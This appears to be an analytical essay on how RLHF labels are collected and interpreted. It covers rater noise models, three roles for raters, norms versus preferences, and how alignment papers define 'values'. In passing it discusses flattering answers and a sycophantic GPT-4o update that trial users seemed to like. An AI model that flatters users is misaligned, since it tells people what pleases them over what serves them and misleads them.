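Here β measures how reliably a person picks the option she values more. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option she values more. With two answers, the labels determine only β multiplied by the difference in value. If raters choose the letter 73% of the time, they could have a β of 1 and value the letter 1 point more than the warning, or a β of 0.5 and value it 2 points more. They could also have a β of −1, which means they tend to pick the answer they want less, and value the *warning* 1 point more.

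People's choices don't rule out the possibility that they generally choose what they want least, though hardly anyone believes this. A 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, shows that favoring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either. Developers assume it isn't true. That assumption is harmless for most comparisons, but with flattery it settles the disputed question of whether people who pick the flattering answer are getting what they want.

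Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace random error with a model of people who have limited time and attention. Such a model could give more weight to choices people make after longer thought, but it would need evidence of how much thought went into each label, which most datasets lack.

### People and procedure together

On the most cautious reading, a dataset describes what certain people chose under certain guidelines, time limits and question formats. A developer needs further evidence to say what the same people would choose under other conditions.

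Every measurement depends on its instrument, but this matters only where the procedure changes the result. For example, detailed guidelines made raters agree far more often about hateful posts, and asking about safety instead of general preference changed the priorities that the labels reflected in the Peking data. Where one answer is plainly bad, almost any procedure gives the same winner, so developers can treat those labels as evidence of what people want.

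Where the procedure does matter, a developer has to choose one, and the right choice depends on what the raters are for.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In *evidence*, raters supply information the designers lack, about either a fact or what a community thinks. In *authority*, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, so their decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if they think it is mistaken.

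Each role calls for a different way of running the work.

| Role | Selecting raters | Instructing them | Checking labels | Combining labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Ask what fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own labels | One verdict per item, with disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Ask what is true, given what they know | Inter-rater agreement | One verdict is usually enough |
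| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask what most people would think | Avoid both agreement and the designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Avoid both agreement and the designers' labels | A fair decision rule, such as majority vote |

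Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a religious minority, and 100 raters say whether the joke is harmful. Thirty say yes, including eight of the ten raters who belong to the minority.

If the raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers' policy determines the correct label. If that policy counts such jokes as harmful, 70 raters made a mistake, and the developer may retrain or replace them. If the raters' labels are evidence about whether the joke does harm, the eight out of ten raters in the affected group may matter more than the 30 out of 100 overall, because people in that group may foresee harms that others miss. If the labels are evidence about public opinion, the finding is that 30% consider the joke harmful, which a single "harmless" label would omit. If the raters have authority to decide, the joke is allowed under majority vote but forbidden under a rule that gives the minority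 a veto. The developer can't use the 100 labels to choose between those rules, because that choice is a question of fairness.

A developer can't combine extension with authority, because raters have authority only if they represent the public independently of the designers' wishes. Developers remove that independence when they select raters for agreement with the designers, train them on the designers' worked examples or overrule them when they differ. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different standards, unless the designers themselves want to follow the facts or the community. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

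Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI named its own researchers' preferences as the target. He classifies Anthropic's early work as evidence because it relied on the wisdom of the crowd. Neither fits its category perfectly, since OpenAI also asked candidates for which groups they could recognize sensitive speech, which treats raters as having knowledge of their own, and Anthropic's Slack discussions made its raters' judgments less independent. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, is an example of authority. In jury learning, a developer explicitly chooses which groups of people decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

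Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to apply. Some may have applied the company's idea, and others their own or their community's. Coyne suggests that such instructions partly explain the low agreement among raters in many datasets. That is plausible, but testing it would require asking different groups of raters to judge the same answers and describing the role differently to each group.

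Coyne recommends settling different kinds of questions in different ways. The company can decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because the product is its own. Judging whether a song lyric is offensive requires evidence about community standards, and judging whether a medication dose is correct requires factual evidence. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, Coyne favors giving authority to a representative group of raters.

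Authority is the hardest of these to put into practice, because the company has to bind itself. Coyne compares this to governments that create independent agencies. But an agency is usually established by law, whereas a company can quietly stop consulting a panel whose decisions it dislikes. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict, such as when the company's standard for helpfulness conflicts with the public's standard for harm. Someone has to settle that conflict too, in one of the three roles.

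### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target. They object that a preference is only an ordering, which records that a rater ranks the letter above the warning but not why. The reason matters in the next case. A rater who chose the letter because she was in a hurry would probably want a different answer to a follow-up question about penalties than one who chose it because she already knew her lease.

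An ordering also can't represent every hard choice. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and still not find them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, and it probably wouldn't. A reward model has to score an answer recommending that she stay higher than, lower than or the same as an answer recommending that she move, and none of these describes her view.

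Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF labels are seldom preferences. Raters usually judge how good an answer is *of its kind*, for instance how well it follows an instruction, rather than say what they would want as users. In their view, RLHF therefore already trains models toward standards for a role, and it is wrong to describe the method as learning human preferences. They propose making those standards the explicit goal and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate them.

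For a general chatbot, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user decide without pretending that one option is best. It respects the values behind a request as well as the request itself, and it may refuse to help the user harm others. On the landlord question, it would probably write the letter and mention the termination clause, whichever of the two original answers most raters had picked. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) extends this approach from AI systems to institutions.

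The difference matters most when people's wants differ from their considered judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. These answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy but not of what the model should do, since they leave out the interests of the stories' writers.

A defender of preferences can reply that a developer who uses norms still depends on people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training models on human judgments of ideal assistance, but the people making those judgments may be as hurried, as divided, and as easily impressed by a confident tone as today's raters. Someone also has to choose the norms, and if the people concerned disagree, a vote or negotiation would draw on their preferences about rules. The defender can add that a model can often predict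 which answer people will choose without information about their reasons.

This is a good argument against the view that norms would fix bad labels, but a weaker one against using norms to state the goal. A written standard gives people something to criticize and the developer a reason to call a popular answer wrong. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. If users' short-term preferences had been the goal, the testers' unease would have been no reason to hold the update back. Reward models predict preferences well on familiar answers without representing people's reasons, but their predictions about jargon were wrong once Bharadwaj and colleagues separated it from the expertise that usually comes with it.

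### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Many papers treat preferences and values as the same thing. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, writes that alignment methods tend to assume that preferences are concrete expressions of values, so a machine that matches people's preferences also matches their values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how common this is. They collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on RLHF and related methods, including InstructGPT, and kept 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

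They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not name a particular group of people whose values they concerned.

The 82% partly reflects the sample, because papers that cite the main works on RLHF are likely to use preference data. It doesn't measure how other research on AI and values uses the terms. But it is more reliable than the 79%. The readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles (kappa 0.47), but only 75% of the time on whether it defined value (kappa 0.22).

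Smart and colleagues' figures on raters are less reliable. They report that 29 of the 94 papers stated how many raters took part, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not give the number. If both figures were right, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

Leaving values undefined is harder to justify in the papers Smart and colleagues reviewed than in a paper about a faster training algorithm, because they had discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes value alignment more broadly, as an ongoing process between people and AI systems that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. A fixed set of labels could be only part of such a process.

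### A better name for the data

An accurate description would state who chose, by what standard and under what conditions. For HelpSteer3, paid raters ranked answers mainly by overall helpfulness, following NVIDIA's guidelines, and NVIDIA then filtered the rankings for agreement. For Arena's data, self-selected visitors chose between answers to their own questions, and these choices are closer to preferences in the everyday sense. The term "comparative judgments" would cover both. "Preference data" is convenient shorthand among specialists who know how the labels were made, but outsiders will take it more literally.

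Describing the data differently would not correct any labels or change how the training formula uses them, but it does affect what people do with the data. A developer that sees the labels as applications of its own guidelines can reasonably drop raters who repeatedly depart from those guidelines. Dropping them would distort the results if the labels are meant to be a survey of what people want.

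Buyers may also rely on such descriptions. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model applies written principles, is value-aligned. They say nobody had independently evaluated the approach. Their account rests on earlier work by one of them, and it concerns the word "values" and a method based largely on AI feedback. But a claim that a model has learned "human preferences" could reassure buyers in the same way.

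The wording also affects who appears responsible for a bad answer. Coyne warns that a company can seem to pass responsibility to its raters by presenting them as independent experts or representatives of the public while still controlling their judgments. Suppose a chatbot misleads a tenant about her notice period. If the company says that people preferred that answer, their taste seems to be at fault, whereas if it says that its raters chose the answer under its guidelines, the tenant can ask to see the guidelines and ask how long the raters had to check the lease.
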